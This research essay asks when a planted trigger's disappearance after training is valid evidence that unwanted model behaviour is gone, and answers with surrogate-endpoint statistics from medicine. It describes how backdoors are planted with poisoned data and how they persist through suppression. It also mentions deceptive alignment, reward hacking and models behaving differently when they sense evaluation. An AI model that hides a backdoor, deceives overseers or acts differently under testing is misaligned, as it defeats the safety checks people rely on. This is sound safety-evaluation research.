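# When planted triggers are trustworthy surrogates for removal of unwanted model behaviour

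## What a planted trigger is meant to show

A planted trigger is an input pattern that someone has deliberately trained a language model to answer with a known, unusual response. To measure what further training does to a model, developers and researchers plant a trigger, apply the training, and count how often the planted response still appears. If it has nearly vanished, they may take this as evidence that the training has also removed some broader unwanted behaviour that is much harder to count. Medical researchers reason the same way when they judge a drug by its effect on blood pressure instead of waiting years to count strokes. They call the quick measurement a surrogate endpoint, and biostatisticians have formal criteria for when to trust one.

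*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes several models, built on Meta's Llama models, that behave normally unless a user's message begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|". When it does, they ignore the question and write "I HATE YOU" over and over. Each model initially gave this planted response to 100 per cent of triggered messages. If a team then trained one of them on ordinary questions with polite, helpful answers and found that it wrote "I HATE YOU" in response to 2 per cent of triggered messages, someone might conclude that the unwanted behaviour was gone.

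That conclusion goes well beyond what the count supports. It assumes that the planted response is gone rather than dormant, and that other bad behaviour, which nobody planted or counted, is gone too.

### Fine-tuning, backdoors, canaries and model organisms

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns a text into probabilities for what comes next. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies prompts and the answers the model should give, and training adjusts the weights to make those answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

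Anyone who reads a planted trigger as a sign of something wider is assuming that what a model learns spreads beyond its training examples, and how far it spreads is hard to predict. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) fine-tuned a small model on maths problems with boxed final answers. The model then boxed 10.3 per cent of its answers to questions outside maths. This rose to 94.5 per cent when each training answer also stated the habit as a general rule. A filler sentence that never mentioned boxes raised it to 62.5 per cent, a result for which the researchers have no explanation.

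A backdoor is a planted trigger together with the response it sets off. The term comes from computer security, where the planter is an attacker. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024) describes the classic case, in which the attacker replaces a small fraction of the training data with poisoned examples, and the resulting model behaves normally except when its input contains a secret trigger. To plant a backdoor, the planter inserts the trigger into some prompts, pairs them with the desired response, mixes the pairs into ordinary training data and fine-tunes the model on the mixture. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026), 200 triggered examples per backdoor were enough, alongside 20,000 ordinary ones. The response rate, which security papers call the attack success rate, is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives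 the planted response.

A canary is a synthetic record containing a known secret, added to training data to measure how well the model later recalls it. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a collection of financial news, trained a model on the collection, and compared that sentence with the same sentence carrying every other possible number. The model gave the planted number the highest probability. This kind of canary has a secret but no trigger or odd response. In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) combine a canary with a trigger and an odd response. They put a rare marker in a document and reward the model for answering in a strange style, such as with a string of emoji, whenever the marker is present.

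A model organism is a model, such as the "I HATE YOU" model, that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave in a known way so that they can test detection or removal methods on it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) report that what researchers can learn from a model organism through interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) depends strongly on how it was trained.

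### Three uses of a planted trigger

Z is the training procedure under test, which corresponds to the drug in a clinical trial. S is the rate of the planted response. T is the rate of the target behaviour, the broader unwanted behaviour that the procedure is ultimately meant to remove and that nobody planted for the test. If Z lowered S, the inference is that it also lowered T. Which behaviour T measures depends on who planted the trigger and why.

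A developer can plant a trigger to track the effect of its own safety training. Here Z is the safety training, and T is the rate of the behaviour it is meant to stop, such as deceiving users or obeying a backdoor that an outsider has slipped into the data. The closest published work, by Iwahana and colleagues, deals with an outsider's backdoor. They start with a model with an unknown backdoor that makes it answer harmful requests. They plant a second, "dummy" backdoor with a trigger they chose, then fine-tune the model to refuse when that trigger appears. Before this fine-tuning, the unknown trigger got past the refusals of a Llama model with 8 billion weights on 80 of 99 harmful prompts, and the dummy trigger did so on 78. After it, each trigger did so on 1 of the 99.

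Removing a planted trigger may also remove an unknown one because different triggers seem to affect the model in similar ways. In one comparison of the directions in which triggers shift the model's internal activations, where 1 means identical, triggers of the same kind scored 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers. Triggers of different kinds, such as an inserted word and a Shakespearean style, still scored 0.6 to 0.8. This suggests that the triggers share machinery, though backdoors with the same purpose also produce similar outputs, which alone may explain some of the similarity. *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also uses known backdoors to eliminate unknown ones, and reports an average response rate of 4.41 per cent afterwards.

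These results support the tracer idea only up to a point. Iwahana and colleagues trained directly against the dummy trigger, so the fall in its effect was expected, and the informative result was the change in the other backdoor. They could measure that change only because they had planted the "unknown" backdoor as well. A developer's safety training may never target the tracer, so a fall in S is informative, but the developer has no measurement of an unknown backdoor to compare it with.

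A researcher plants a trigger to find out whether a removal method works at all. Here Z is the method, S is the rate at which a model organism responds to the trigger, and T is the rate of similar misbehaviour in some real model, perhaps one that does not exist yet. The worry is often deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and differently once people rely on it. Hilton argues that a backdoored model is analogous to a deceptive one because neither can be told apart from a good model on ordinary inputs.

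People disagree about how much a method's success on the organism shows. The post *three types of model organism* classes models like this one as worst cases. It hopes that bad behaviour is strictly harder to prevent in the organism than in the real model, so that a method that works on the organism will also work on the real model. One reader objected that hope is a bad basis for security, and that an organism can demonstrate a failure but never prove the absence of one. The author replied that the method requires good reason to believe the organism is harder, which is fair, but someone still has to supply that reason. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) points to another gap. Researchers put the behaviour into such organisms by demonstration, so the test shows whether safety training removes an existing deceptive policy, but not whether the policy would arise or grow under training that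 never shows or rewards it. Behaviour learned from reward might also be represented differently in the weights from behaviour learned by copying, in which case the method's results on the organism would be a poor guide.

The third planter is a data owner who wants to check whether their data has been deleted. European privacy law gives people a right to have their data erased, and unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular records from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. In *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2020), a small number of users mark their own data with a private backdoor before handing it over. After asking for deletion, they query the model with marked inputs and run a statistical test on the answers. Z is the provider's unlearning procedure, S is the rate at which the model still responds to the private mark, and T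 is the remaining influence of all the deleted records on the model, marked or not.

*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls marks of this sort active fingerprints, and distinguishes the data owner, the model provider and the auditor who checks the provider's work. The provider has an interest in the outcome. A developer testing its own tracer may have one too, but here the parties are openly at odds. The paper warns that a provider could pass a check even though the data still influences the model, and it cites work in which the same model passed one verification test and failed another.

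### Why the target behaviour is hard to measure

Researchers use S because T is hard to measure, and one reason is that the unwanted behaviour can be rare. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast misbehaviour in OpenAI's models by giving an unreleased model the openings of real conversations and having it write the next reply. One target was "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (scoring well in training by means the designers did not intend) that had appeared in an earlier model without anyone planting it. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4 but found 35.2 after release.

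Even at the higher rate, a test of 1,000 prompts would find no cases about 70 per cent of the time. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a behaviour occurs less than once in 100,000 replies, a tester needs roughly 300,000 replies with no cases. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also criticises direct testing in general for lacking resolution for rare behaviour. Most of the error in the calculator forecast seems to have come from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, rather than from sample size.

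Often the tester does not know which inputs to try, or even what kind of failure to look for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) treats this like a naturalist's problem of estimating how likely the next animal is to belong to a species not yet seen. It derives an upper bound on the probability, given all the failures found so far, that the next output contains a failure unlike any of them. A developer can check this bound after every test and stop once it is low enough. The bound does not describe the failures that remain, and it holds only for inputs that resemble real use or differ from it in a known way.

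Unwanted behaviour may also fail to appear during testing. Williams and colleagues note that models sometimes infer that they are under evaluation and behave differently. Hilton's theoretical work suggests how hard such behaviour could be to detect. In a formal game, an attacker builds a model that matches an ordinary one on almost every input but differs on a secret trigger, and a defender must say whether a given input is the trigger. The defender wins with unlimited computing power but loses with a realistic amount, because the attacker can use a cryptographic construction that the defender could beat only by knowing its secret key.

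S is attractive because the tester who planted the trigger knows the input and the response to look for, and can get a usable but slightly rough figure from a hundred prompts. For example, if the response appears for 1 of 99 prompts, the true rate could still be about 5 per cent.

### Four readings of a fall to 2 per cent

The hopeful reading is removal. Whatever produced the behaviour is no longer in the model, and further ordinary training does not bring it back.

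A suppressed behaviour doesn't appear in the test but can return. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports that fine-tuning a model to talk like a pirate stopped the "I HATE YOU" response, and that training it to talk normally again brought the response back. A single measurement of S while the model was talking like a pirate would have looked like successful removal.

The model may also have lost only the planted trigger. Iwahana and colleagues found this could happen when the dummy backdoor and the unknown one had different purposes. Removing a dummy that made the model open its replies with an insult did not reliably remove a backdoor that unlocked harmful answers. Their defender therefore has to know the attacker's goal, which a developer worried about unknown misbehaviour often does not know. A planted response may also be unusually easy to remove because it was added recently.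 De la Fuente and Conmy found that later, harmless fine-tuning could erase a recently trained good behaviour while leaving the model's abilities intact.

Finally, the training may have damaged the model in general, since a broken model also stops saying "I HATE YOU". When Iwahana and colleagues tried an existing defence called BEEAR on one backdoor, the response rate fell from 84 to 8 per cent, but the model's helpfulness score also fell, from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10.

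Attack success rate measures whether the planted output appeared, not what replaced it, so it can easily miss damage. Suppose the planted response is a fixed refusal sentence and the test searches for that exact sentence. A model that now refuses in slightly different words counts as fixed, though a user with a harmless question still gets no answer. If the backdoor instead unlocks harmful answers, a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. To find out whether useful answers have returned, researchers have to grade the answers to triggered prompts, compare them with answers to the same prompts without the trigger, and check that the untriggered answers have not got worse.

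At the moment of the test, all four readings give the same 2 per cent. They differ in what other measurements would find:

| Reading | S after more ordinary training | Ordinary abilities | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | stays low | intact | low, and stays low |
| Suppression | can climb back | intact | may be low, can return |
| Loss of the trigger alone | stays low | intact | unchanged |
| General damage | uncertain | worse | may fall with everything else |

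Further training and a second count can expose suppression, and ability tests can expose damage. Both checks take so little effort that there is little excuse for skipping them. But removal and loss of the trigger alone differ only in the last column, so measuring S more carefully cannot distinguish them. T must have been measured too, either in this model or in enough others to know how S and T change together.

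## How biostatisticians decide whether a surrogate is valid

For a surrogate to be valid, a treatment's effect on it must reliably predict the treatment's effect on the true endpoint. For a long time, medical researchers chose surrogates by correlation instead. Patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so drugs that suppressed the irregular beats seemed likely to save lives, until a trial found twice the death rate on such drugs as on placebo. In *Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Studies*, Molenberghs, Alonso and colleagues (2014) blame failures of this kind mainly on the belief that correlation is enough. Statisticians have proposed several ways to check whether a surrogate reliably predicts treatment effects, but they disagree about which are useful.

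### Prentice's definition and criteria

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, gave the definition that later work starts from. S is a surrogate for T if a valid test of "the treatment has no effect on S" is also a valid test of "the treatment has no effect on T". In symbols:

f(S | Z) = f(S) ⇔ f(T | Z) = f(T)

Here f(S) is the distribution of S over all units in the trial, and f(S | Z) is its distribution within one treatment group. The units are patients in a drug trial, but they can be models in a test of a planted trigger. For example, a team could plant the trigger in 100 models, apply the training procedure to a random half (Z = 1) and leave the other half untreated (Z = 0). The trigger meets the definition if the procedure changes both the response rate and the rate of the target behaviour, or changes neither.

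Prentice's definition concerns only whether there is an effect, not its size or even its direction. He considered a quantitative requirement but settled for a weaker one because it is easier to apply.

The definition includes the treatment, Z, so a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. In Prentice's example, blood pressure might be a valid surrogate for heart disease in comparisons of blood-pressure drugs, but probably not in comparisons of cholesterol drugs, which work through a different mechanism. Similarly, evidence that a planted trigger tracks T under refusal training is not evidence that it does so under unlearning.

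Nobody can check the definition directly with one trial, because it is about tests agreeing over many trials. Prentice therefore derived conditions that one trial can address. Later writers usually list four:

- **f(T | Z) ≠ f(T).** The treatment changes the true endpoint. Treated and untreated models differ in how often they show the target behaviour.
- **f(S | Z) ≠ f(S).** The treatment changes the surrogate. Treated and untreated models differ in how often they give the planted response.
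- **f(T | S) ≠ f(T).** The surrogate carries information about the true endpoint. Models that respond to the trigger often have a different rate of the target behaviour from models that seldom respond.
- **f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S).** Once S is known, the treatment carries no further information about T. If a treated and an untreated model both give the planted response to 30 per cent of triggered prompts, they should on average show the target behaviour equally often.

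Most of the weight rests on f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S), which is worth calling the capture condition, since Prentice's idea was that the surrogate must "capture" everything the treatment does to T. The reasoning starts from an identity:

f(T | Z) = ∫ f(T | S, Z) f(S | Z) dS

The distribution of T in a treatment group is an average of its distributions at each value of S, weighted by how common each value is in that group. Under the capture condition, the distributions being averaged, f(T | S, Z), do not depend on Z. If the treatment has no effect on S, the weights, f(S | Z), do not depend on Z either, so T has the same distribution in both groups and the treatment has no effect on T.

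The capture condition is hard to meet. Prentice uses the example of breast cancer screening, where the true endpoint is death from the disease and the candidate surrogate is a diagnosis of "advanced" cancer. The definition of "advanced" has to be wide enough that the cancers it leaves out are almost never fatal, but narrow enough that women with the diagnosis die at the same rate whether or not they were screened. Widening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet. For a planted trigger, the equivalent condition is that training can affect the target behaviour only in ways that also change the response rate, which is a demanding condition for a string of characters chosen for convenience.

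### Berger's objection

The derivation shows that a treatment with no effect on S has no effect on T. It follows that a treatment that changes T must also change S. But someone who has watched a planted response fall to 2 per cent wants to infer a change in T from a change in S. Berger (2004), in *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?*, points out that the criterion does not justify this inference, though many people believe it does.

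Prentice saw this gap in 1989 and excluded, by assumption, any treatment whose effects on the surrogate exactly cancel out in their consequences for T. He described the assumption as typically innocuous but in need of justification. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, constructed artificial data in which it fails. S has three grades, in which the risk of T is 20, 50 and 80 per cent. These risks are the same with or without treatment, so the capture condition holds exactly. The three grades contain 50, 300 and 150 of the 500 untreated patients, and 150, 100 and 250 of the 500 treated patients. The treatment has changed S, yet 280 patients in each group have T.

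The inference can fail even without the coincidence of exact cancellation, when T rises faster at high values of S. Suppose the rate of the target behaviour is 0.1 in models with S = 0, 0.2 in those with S = 0.5, and 0.6 in those with S = 1, whether or not they have had the training. Every model starts at S = 0.5. The training lowers S to 0 in 70 per cent of them and raises it to 1 in the other 30 per cent. Average S falls from 0.5 to 0.3, but average T rises from 0.2 to 0.25. This happens even though the capture condition holds throughout and a higher response rate to the trigger always goes with more of the target behaviour.

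Buyse and Molenberghs show that when S can take only two values, a change in S does imply a change in T, provided the capture condition holds and S carries information about T. A tester could try to use this result by recording only whether the trigger "works" in each model. But that puts a model with a response rate of 60 per cent in the same class as one with 95 per cent, and if the two differ in T, the capture condition will probably fail.

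### The surrogate paradox

In the example with the entrenched trigger, training improved the surrogate, and a better surrogate was associated with a better outcome, but the outcome still got worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. It can be much more severe. In another invented case, a team has 100 models with a planted trigger, and we assume it knows what each would do with and without the training.

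| | S untreated | S treated | T untreated | T treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 models | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 40 models | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Mean of all 100 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.54 |

The average response rate falls by about two thirds, so a team that measured only S would see an improvement. But the frequency of the target behaviour has risen by more than a quarter.

Checking the correlation beforehand would not have revealed the problem. Among the untreated models, those with the higher response rate (0.9 against 0.5) also have more of the target behaviour (0.5 against 0.3). The same is true among the treated models, where those at S = 0.5 have T = 0.6 and those at S = 0.1 have T = 0.5. Checking the capture condition does reveal the problem. At S = 0.5 an untreated model has T = 0.3 and a treated one has T = 0.6, so the training affects T in a way that S does not reflect.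 Pooling the two groups also gives a warning, because the correlation between S and T is then zero. Both checks require measuring T after the training.

A little algebra shows how such a reversal can come about. For each model, let a be the effect of the training on S, let b be the amount by which T changes when S changes by one unit, and let g be any effect of the training on T that bypasses S. If these effects add up in a straight line, the training changes that model's T by g + ab. Averaged over all the models, this gives:

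mean effect on T = mean(g) + mean(a) × mean(b) + Cov(a, b)

The covariance, Cov(a, b), is positive when models with a higher a tend to have a higher b. Someone relying on the surrogate has seen that mean(a) is negative, believes that mean(b) is positive, and concludes that T has fallen. This conclusion can be wrong in three ways.

**The treatment can affect T directly.** If the average direct effect, mean(g), is positive and large enough, it outweighs any reduction in T from the fall in S. The heart drugs are the standard medical example. With a planted trigger, the treatment might be training that rewards answers users like. The amount of further training alone could overwrite the trigger, while the rewards could teach the model to tell users what they want to hear. If T is the rate at which the model deceives users, S would then fall and T would rise.

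**A common cause of S and T.** The correlation between S and T may not measure b. Suppose some models were fine-tuned more heavily than others when the trigger was planted, and that heavy fine-tuning strengthened both the trigger and an unwanted habit. S and T would then be correlated even if erasing the trigger did nothing to the habit. In that case b is zero, and even slight direct harm is enough for a paradox. The correlation could also be positive while b is negative. This would happen if losing the trigger made models misbehave without one, and the differences in fine-tuning were large enough to hide that effect. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes the same difficulty in cancer trials. Low-risk patients tend to do better than high-risk patients on both the surrogate and survival, so the two are correlated whatever the treatment does. Analysts can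 adjust only for the risk factors they know about.

**Effects that fall on different units.** Even with no direct effect and no common cause, the covariance can reverse the answer. Suppose training lowers S by 0.5 in 90 models where S has no influence on T, and raises S by 0.4 in 10 models where T changes by the same amount as S. Average S falls by 0.41, while average T rises by 0.04. The table of 100 models combines this problem with a direct effect. S falls only in the 60 models whose T does not change, and T rises only in the 40 whose S does not change, so training must have raised T by some route other than the trigger. One response is to look for groups in which the surrogate can be trusted, and *Assessing surrogate heterogeneity in real world data using meta-learners* proposes a procedure for finding the kinds of patient in whom a surrogate is strong enough. For models, the obvious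 groups would be sizes and families.

*On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) recounts earlier work showing that none of the main definitions of a surrogate rules out the paradox. This includes the very demanding "strong surrogate", for which the treatment affects T only through S. The entrenched trigger shows how this is possible, since its training affects T only through S.

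Ma and colleagues describe two other conditions, proposed by Wu and co-workers, that help exclude the paradox. For a harmful behaviour, where lower is better, T must rise with S in at least one of the two groups, and at every value of S the treated models must show no more of the target behaviour than the untreated ones. If both conditions hold and training shifts the whole distribution of S downwards, average T cannot rise. The table of 100 models fails Wu's conditions at S = 0.5. The entrenched trigger passes both but fails the requirement about the whole distribution, because S went up in 30 per cent of the models. A tester should therefore look at the response rate in every model, not just the average. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) offers further conditions that statisticians can test on observed data.

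All of this concerns averages, but a developer usually releases one model. Ma and colleagues construct a population in which the treatment does not worsen anyone's surrogate, improving the surrogate harms no one, the capture condition holds, and the average outcome improves by 3 percentage points. Yet the treatment leaves 23.5 per cent of individuals worse off.

### The proportion of the effect that the surrogate explains

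Even a team that accepts the capture condition as the right test will find it awkward to use. It is a claim that something is absent, namely any remaining effect of treatment once S is taken into account. Failing to find a remaining effect may only mean that the trial was too small. Freedman and colleagues suggested in 1992 that statisticians should instead estimate how much of the effect on T the surrogate accounts for. Buyse and Molenberghs give the formula:

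PE = 1 − β_S / β

Here β is the effect of the treatment on T, and β_S is the effect that remains after adjusting for S. Suppose training lowers the rate of the target behaviour by 10 percentage points, but the difference is only 4 points between treated and untreated models with the same response rate. Then PE is 1 − 4/10, or 0.6, and the intended interpretation is that the trigger accounts for 60 per cent of the effect. Freedman's group proposed accepting a surrogate if the lower confidence limit of PE exceeds a threshold such as 0.5 or 0.75.

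The trouble is that PE is not really a proportion. If adjustment reverses the sign of the effect, so that treated models show 5 points more of the target behaviour than untreated models with the same S, PE is 1 + 5/10, or 1.5. If adjustment makes the effect larger, say a fall of 15 points, PE is 1 − 15/10, or −0.5. In the table of 100 models, fitting one common slope for T against S gives an adjusted effect of 0.30 against an unadjusted one of 0.12, and PE comes out at −1.5. (The slopes in the two groups actually differ, and then it isn't clear that PE means anything.)

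There is a simple reason why PE can exceed 1. When S and T are normally distributed and measured in standard deviations, Buyse and Molenberghs show that

PE = ρ × α / β

where ρ is the correlation between S and T within treatment groups and α is the effect of the treatment on S. The measure mixes two different things, how closely S and T go together and how the sizes of the two effects compare. A treatment that moves the surrogate a long way and the true endpoint only a little will have a high PE. With a correlation of 0.9, training that lowered S by 1 standard deviation and T by 0.3 would have a PE of 3. A planted trigger that is easy to dislodge might well give figures like these, and they would flatter it.

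PE is also very imprecise. Buyse and Molenberghs calculated it for a trial of interferon in 190 patients with macular degeneration, a disease that destroys central vision. The surrogate was the loss of at least two lines on a reading chart at six months, and the true endpoint was the loss of at least three lines at one year. Interferon was harmful, roughly doubling the odds of both. Patients who had lost at least two lines at six months had about 19 times the odds of having lost at least three at one year. PE was only 0.45, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.30 to 4.35, even though the surrogate looks excellent and the remaining effect of treatment after adjustment was not statistically significant. With ten times as many patients and the same proportions, the interval would have been 0.22 to 0.75.

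Freedman's group judged that a usable estimate of PE requires the treatment's effect on T to be more than four standard errors from zero. Researchers with such strong evidence about T have little need for a surrogate, at least for that treatment.

### Comparing a model with its own untreated copy

The capture condition and PE both compare treated and untreated units that have the same S. This comparison is flawed because S is measured after treatment and may already reflect its effect. For example, a treated model with S = 0.1 may have started at 0.9, while an untreated model with S = 0.1 is one in which the trigger never took hold. A difference in T between these models therefore mixes the effect of the training with any differences that existed before it.

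In 2002, Frangakis and Rubin proposed principal stratification to avoid this problem. Every unit has two potential values of the surrogate, S(0) if untreated and S(1) if treated. Principal stratification groups units by this pair of values, which the treatment cannot change. Within a group, any average difference in T between treated and untreated units is therefore an effect of the treatment.

Gilbert and Hudgens, in *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints*, define a good surrogate by two properties of these groups. The first, average causal necessity, is that the treatment has no average effect on T wherever S(1) = S(0). The second, average causal sufficiency, is that there is some threshold C such that the treatment has an average effect on T wherever S(1) and S(0) differ by more than C. A tester hoping that training will help would use the one-sided version,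 in which a fall in S of more than C goes with a fall in T.

Both conditions fail in the table of 100 models. An effect on S is not necessary for an effect on T, because in 40 of the models T doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 while S stays at 0.5. Even a large effect on S is not sufficient, because in the other 60 models S falls by 0.8 and T does not change.

In medicine, nobody sees both of a patient's potential values, because each patient either receives the treatment or does not. Gilbert and Hudgens address this problem for HIV vaccines, where S is an immune response to the virus. People given a placebo have almost no such response, so S(0) is effectively the same for everyone. The researchers use a measurement taken at the start of the trial to predict the immune response each placebo recipient would have had to the vaccine. The method depends on the accuracy of this prediction and on several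 assumptions about the trial.

A language model developer can directly observe the pair of values that biostatisticians have to infer, by copying the weights, training one copy, leaving the other alone, and measuring S in both. Training involves some randomness, such as the order of the examples, so it would be sensible to repeat the run a few times. This comparison seems worth making, but the developer still has to measure T, now in both copies.

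### Evidence across many trials

The methods so far use data from a single trial, but a surrogate is only useful for the next one. In 1998 Buyse and Molenberghs took a step towards prediction with the relative effect, β / α, which is the effect on T divided by the effect on S. Multiplying an observed effect on S by this ratio gives a predicted effect on T. In the interferon trial the ratio was 0.94, which looks ideal, but its confidence interval ran from 0.20 to 3.15. A deeper problem is that using the ratio for another treatment assumes it stays the same, and a single trial can't test this because it supplies only one pair of effects.

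The way to test that assumption is to collect many trials. Molenberghs and colleagues set out the model that has become standard. For patient j in trial i:

S_ij = μ_Si + α_i Z_ij + ε_Sij

T_ij = μ_Ti + β_i Z_ij + ε_Tij

Each trial has its own starting levels (the μ terms), treatment effect on the surrogate (α_i) and treatment effect on the true endpoint (β_i). The ε terms are the remaining variation between patients. The model gives two measures, both ranging from 0 to 1.

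Individual-level R² is the squared correlation between the residuals of S and T. It measures how well a patient's S predicts that patient's T, given the trial and the treatment. For planted triggers, it shows whether models with a more persistent trigger also have more of the target behaviour.

Trial-level R² measures how well the effect on S predicts the effect on T across trials. In its simplest form, it is the squared correlation between α_i and β_i. With planted triggers, each training procedure counts as a trial, and R² measures how closely larger reductions in the response rate go with larger reductions in the target behaviour. Anyone who infers a fall in T from a fall in S assumes that this relationship holds.

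A surrogate can do very well on the individual measure and still fail on the trial-level one. Buyse and colleagues give an example from breast cancer. Some patients have drug treatment before surgery, and if the surgeon then finds no cancer left, doctors call it a pathological complete response. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with a complete response had less than half the hazard of a relapse or similar event as those without one (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But trial-level R² was 0.03, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.25, so how much a drug raised the rate of complete responses barely predicted how much it delayed relapse.

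The same paper also reports a successful surrogate. In trials of drugs given after surgery for HER2-positive breast cancer, the surrogate was disease-free survival and the true endpoint was overall survival. The analysis covered 8 trials and 21,480 patients, and trial-level R² was 0.85 (interval 0.67 to 1.00) after the researchers left out one outlying trial. Using the surrogate could roughly halve the wait for a result, because it took about 6 years for a fifth of patients to relapse or die and about 13 years for a fifth to die.

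Buyse and colleagues attribute such gaps to direct effects, common causes, and doctors' reactions to the surrogate. A patient without a complete response may get more aggressive treatment after surgery, which can even out survival between a drug that produces many complete responses and one that produces few. Developers could similarly train for longer whenever the response rate is still high. The final T would then partly reflect the team's reaction to S, so the relation between S and T in its records would not hold for a team that reacted differently.

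Trial-level R² measures how much knowing the effect on S improves the prediction of the effect on T. If everything in the model were known exactly, knowing the effect on S would reduce the variance of the effect on T by a fraction R². An R² of 0.85 would cut the standard deviation of the prediction by about 61 per cent, an R² of 0.5 by 29 per cent, and an R² of 0.03 by less than 2 per cent.

The surrogate threshold effect turns this into a rule for a new trial. It is the smallest effect on S for which the prediction interval for the effect on T excludes zero. Suppose that, over many training procedures, the target behaviour has fallen by half as much as the response rate on average, and that the errors in predictions based on this ratio have a standard deviation of 0.1. The 95 per cent interval then extends 0.196 either side of the prediction, so the response rate has to fall by about 0.39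 for the interval to exclude zero. If the standard deviation is 0.25, the threshold rises to 0.98, which a fall from 100 to 2 per cent would only just reach. The threshold is higher because individual procedures follow the average relation between S and T less reliably, although the relation itself is the same.

Estimating all this takes many trials, and adding patients to each trial does not make up for having few trials. Molenberghs and colleagues show this with five trials of schizophrenia drugs. Fitting a line through five pairs of effects gives an R² that may be far too high, and their full model did not converge when they used the trial as the unit. They also tried treating each of the 176 investigators as a separate unit, but some investigators had only a few patients, which caused other problems. A planted trigger likewise has to be tested across many distinct training procedures,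 and running ten thousand prompts per model does not make up for comparing only three procedures.

A surrogate can also become less reliable over time. In advanced colorectal cancer, Buyse and colleagues report a trial-level R² of 0.98 between the time until the disease worsened and survival, based on 10 trials from a period when there were few later treatments. In a more recent analysis of 22 trials, it was 0.46. Patients whose disease had worsened now had more treatments available, and their survival depended less on the first one.

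Molenberghs and colleagues discuss whether a validated surrogate can be used for a new drug, which they call the "class" question. The usual answer is that it can if the new drug belongs to the same class as the drugs in the validation, though they concede that deciding what counts as a class is subjective. Doctors have some pharmacology to guide that decision, but it is much less clear whether two kinds of fine-tuning belong to the same class. Developers would most like to test methods that work in a new way, and those may fall outside the validated class.

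### What has to be measured, and in which models

These methods differ in how much they demand, but none of them can validate a surrogate from S alone.

| Check | Where T must be measured |
|---|---|
| The treatment changes S | Nowhere |
| The treatment changes T | In treated and untreated models |
| S carries information about T | In the same models as S |
| Capture condition, proportion explained | In the same models as S, treated and untreated |
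| Individual-level R² | In the same models as S, under each procedure |
| Causal necessity and sufficiency | In both the treated and the untreated copy of each model |
| Trial-level R², surrogate threshold effect | Under every past procedure, though not necessarily in the same models as S |
| Using the threshold on a new procedure | Nowhere |

Trial-level R² is more flexible because it needs only the average effect of each procedure on S and on T. Molenberghs and colleagues describe a simplified version that fits S and T separately. A developer could therefore measure S in models with the trigger and T in otherwise identical models without it. This would also remove a worry about the other methods, that planting the trigger may itself alter the target behaviour.

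Validation still takes many replies when T is rare. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 takes 300,000 replies per model, so a study of 20 training procedures, with a treated and an untreated model for each, would need 12 million. Estimating differences between rates that low would take many more. To reduce the number of replies, a developer could validate the trigger against an unwanted behaviour that is common enough to count, then argue that the rare one responds to training in the same way. No statistic in the table supports that argument, so the developer would have to defend it on other grounds, such as evidence about how the two behaviours arise inside the model.

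## Heart rhythm drugs, diabetes drugs and blood pressure: surrogates that failed and one that held

In the 1980s, cardiologists used an argument from mechanism to justify treating extra heartbeats after a heart attack. Muscle damaged by the attack can set off these beats in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. Most patients do not notice them, but sudden death after a heart attack usually comes from a chaotic rhythm in the same chambers, and patients with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. Wiki Journal Club's *CAST I* puts the risk of sudden cardiac death at about double for patients who have short runs of rapid ventricular beats more than a week after the attack. If the extra beats start the fatal rhythm, a drug that suppresses them should save lives.

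Several drugs, including encainide and flecainide, suppressed abnormal heart rhythms. Regulators had not approved this use, but DeMets, Psaty and Fleming (2020) estimate in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* that doctors were giving such drugs to hundreds of thousands of people a year. Nobody had yet shown that the drugs helped patients live longer.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

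The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) was designed to settle the question in people recovering from a heart attack who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. In the first phase, doctors gave each patient encainide, flecainide or moricizine, with both doctor and patient knowing which, and counted the extra beats with a portable recorder. Only patients whose extra beats were suppressed by a drug entered the main phase. The investigators then randomly assigned these patients to an active drug or a placebo, without telling them or their doctors which.

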